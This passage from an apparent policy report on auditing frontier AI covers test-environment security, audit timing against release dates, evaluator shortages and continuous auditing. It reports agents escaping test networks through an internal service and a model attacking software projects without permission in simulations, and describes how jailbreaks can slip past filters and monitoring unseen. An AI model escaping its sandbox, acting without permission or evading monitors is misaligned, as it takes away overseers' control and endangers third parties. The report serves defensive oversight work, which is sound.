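OpenAI, AISI and Irregular all lost control of a test in the same month, although all three specialise in this work. An auditor therefore needs a written security standard as much as a developer does. The two August disclosures suggest some requirements:

- The test network stays closed to the internet unless the auditor can justify a particular connection.
- Somebody watches each run of an agent as it happens and can stop it.
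- Invented targets use addresses that cannot belong to anyone. The internet's naming rules reserve endings such as ".test" for this purpose.
- A second person confirms that the task can be solved as intended.
- The auditor tells the developer and anyone affected within a fixed time. OpenAI learned of AISI's incident on 3 August, six days after AISI discovered it.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar point about monitoring, warning that detection after the fact "will not be enough" (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). Newer models may need closer monitoring, as UK AISI reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

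The requirements should depend on the test. When Larch's auditor sends 300 questions to a chatbot, the main danger is that someone will leak a dangerous answer, so secure storage matters most. Testing an agent that can run programs also requires a closed network. Closing the network makes a cyber test less realistic, since real attackers use the internet. An auditor could keep copies of common tools on an internal server, but OpenAI's agents escaped through an internal service of that kind. Someone would therefore have to try to break the server before the test.

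A licensing body could make such a standard a condition of every auditor's licence. Developers would benefit because they would know what to expect from any auditor they let in. Auditors would benefit too if the law made developers admit anyone who met the standard, because a developer could no longer use vague security worries to keep out a strict auditor.

### Audits and release dates

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 and launched GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, 75 days later. About two months after that, OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2. Even an AAL-1 audit can take a few months, and the higher levels take longer.

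If an audit starts on release day and the next model arrives 75 days later, customers have the results for only part of the time:

| Length of the audit | Share of the 75 days left when the report appears |
|---|---|
| 28 days, or the EU code's 20 working days | 63% |
| 60 days | 20% |
| 90 days | None; the report is 15 days late |

Starting the audit before the model's release would help, but the developer may still be changing the safeguards then, as OpenAI was with GPT-5.5. A report that comes out after a newer model has been released is still useful if the old model stays on sale or the new one has the same filter.

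A law could make developers wait for the audit, but legislators will want to limit the delay. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy research group, examined a proposal that would require CAISI to test models before release but let developers go ahead if it missed a deadline. The Institute points out that this rule depends on CAISI's capacity to finish on time. If CAISI were understaffed, models would be released without anyone deciding that they were safe. The Institute also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government could assess them faster than a private profession that has to start from nothing.

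### Too few people

Money is becoming less of an obstacle for the best-known evaluators. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. If Anthropic and Accenture each invest $1 billion over five years, together they will spend $400 million a year. That would pay for 400 of the $1 million audits that can detect negligence each year, far more than a handful of developers need.

Qualified people are scarcer. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole profession numbers only a few hundred. If each of the six companies in the White House accord took six evaluators, as Anthropic has, they would need 36. But Chiodo thinks an audit team must match the development team role for role, because a team cannot audit a role it does not understand. If that took 25 people per company, the six companies would need 150, perhaps half the profession. Many of the rest would have the wrong skills,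 since an expert in AI alignment may know little about pathogens.

An auditor can save staff time by reusing work. METR lists nine assessments of individual models or groups of models in 2025, but none between 19 November 2025 and 26 June 2026, when it assessed whole companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers provided their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when models are released.

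### Continuous auditing and partial retests

In continuous auditing, the auditor watches a company all year instead of starting again with each model. At Larch, it might receive the alert log every day, send a few harmful requests every week from ordinary accounts, and learn of changes to the filter before they take effect. When a new model arrived, the auditor would already know the staff and the systems. If it had been reading the log daily, it could have noticed during the weekend that the alert was still waiting.

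Continuous auditing can miss problems that don't appear in the data it collects. A jailbreak that gets past Larch's monitoring leaves no alert in the log, so a month without alerts may mean that nobody attacked the filter or that an attack succeeded. Weekly requests also give Larch a steady supply of test questions to train on. Auditors who see a problem every day may come to regard it as normal.

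A partial retest saves time by repeating only the tests that a change could affect. If Larch rewrote its rules for reviewing alerts, the auditor could check the new rules without hiring another red team. But safeguards affect one another. If Larch replaced the model but kept the filter, which learned to recognise dangerous answers in the old model's style, the filter might miss the same information when the new model wrote it in code or another language. An auditor who retested only the model would miss this problem.

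Short retests can also miss small declines. If the new model raised the filter's miss rate from 0.5% to 1.5%, a check with 50 harmful requests would have about a 47% chance of finding no misses (0.985⁵⁰), compared with about 1% for the full set of 300.

Attackers can also improve while Larch changes nothing. If somebody published a new jailbreak that worked on Larch's filter, the fingerprints of the model and filter would still match those of the versions the auditor had tested, so nothing would trigger a retest. The auditor would therefore have to try new public jailbreaks as they appeared and bring in a fresh red team from time to time.
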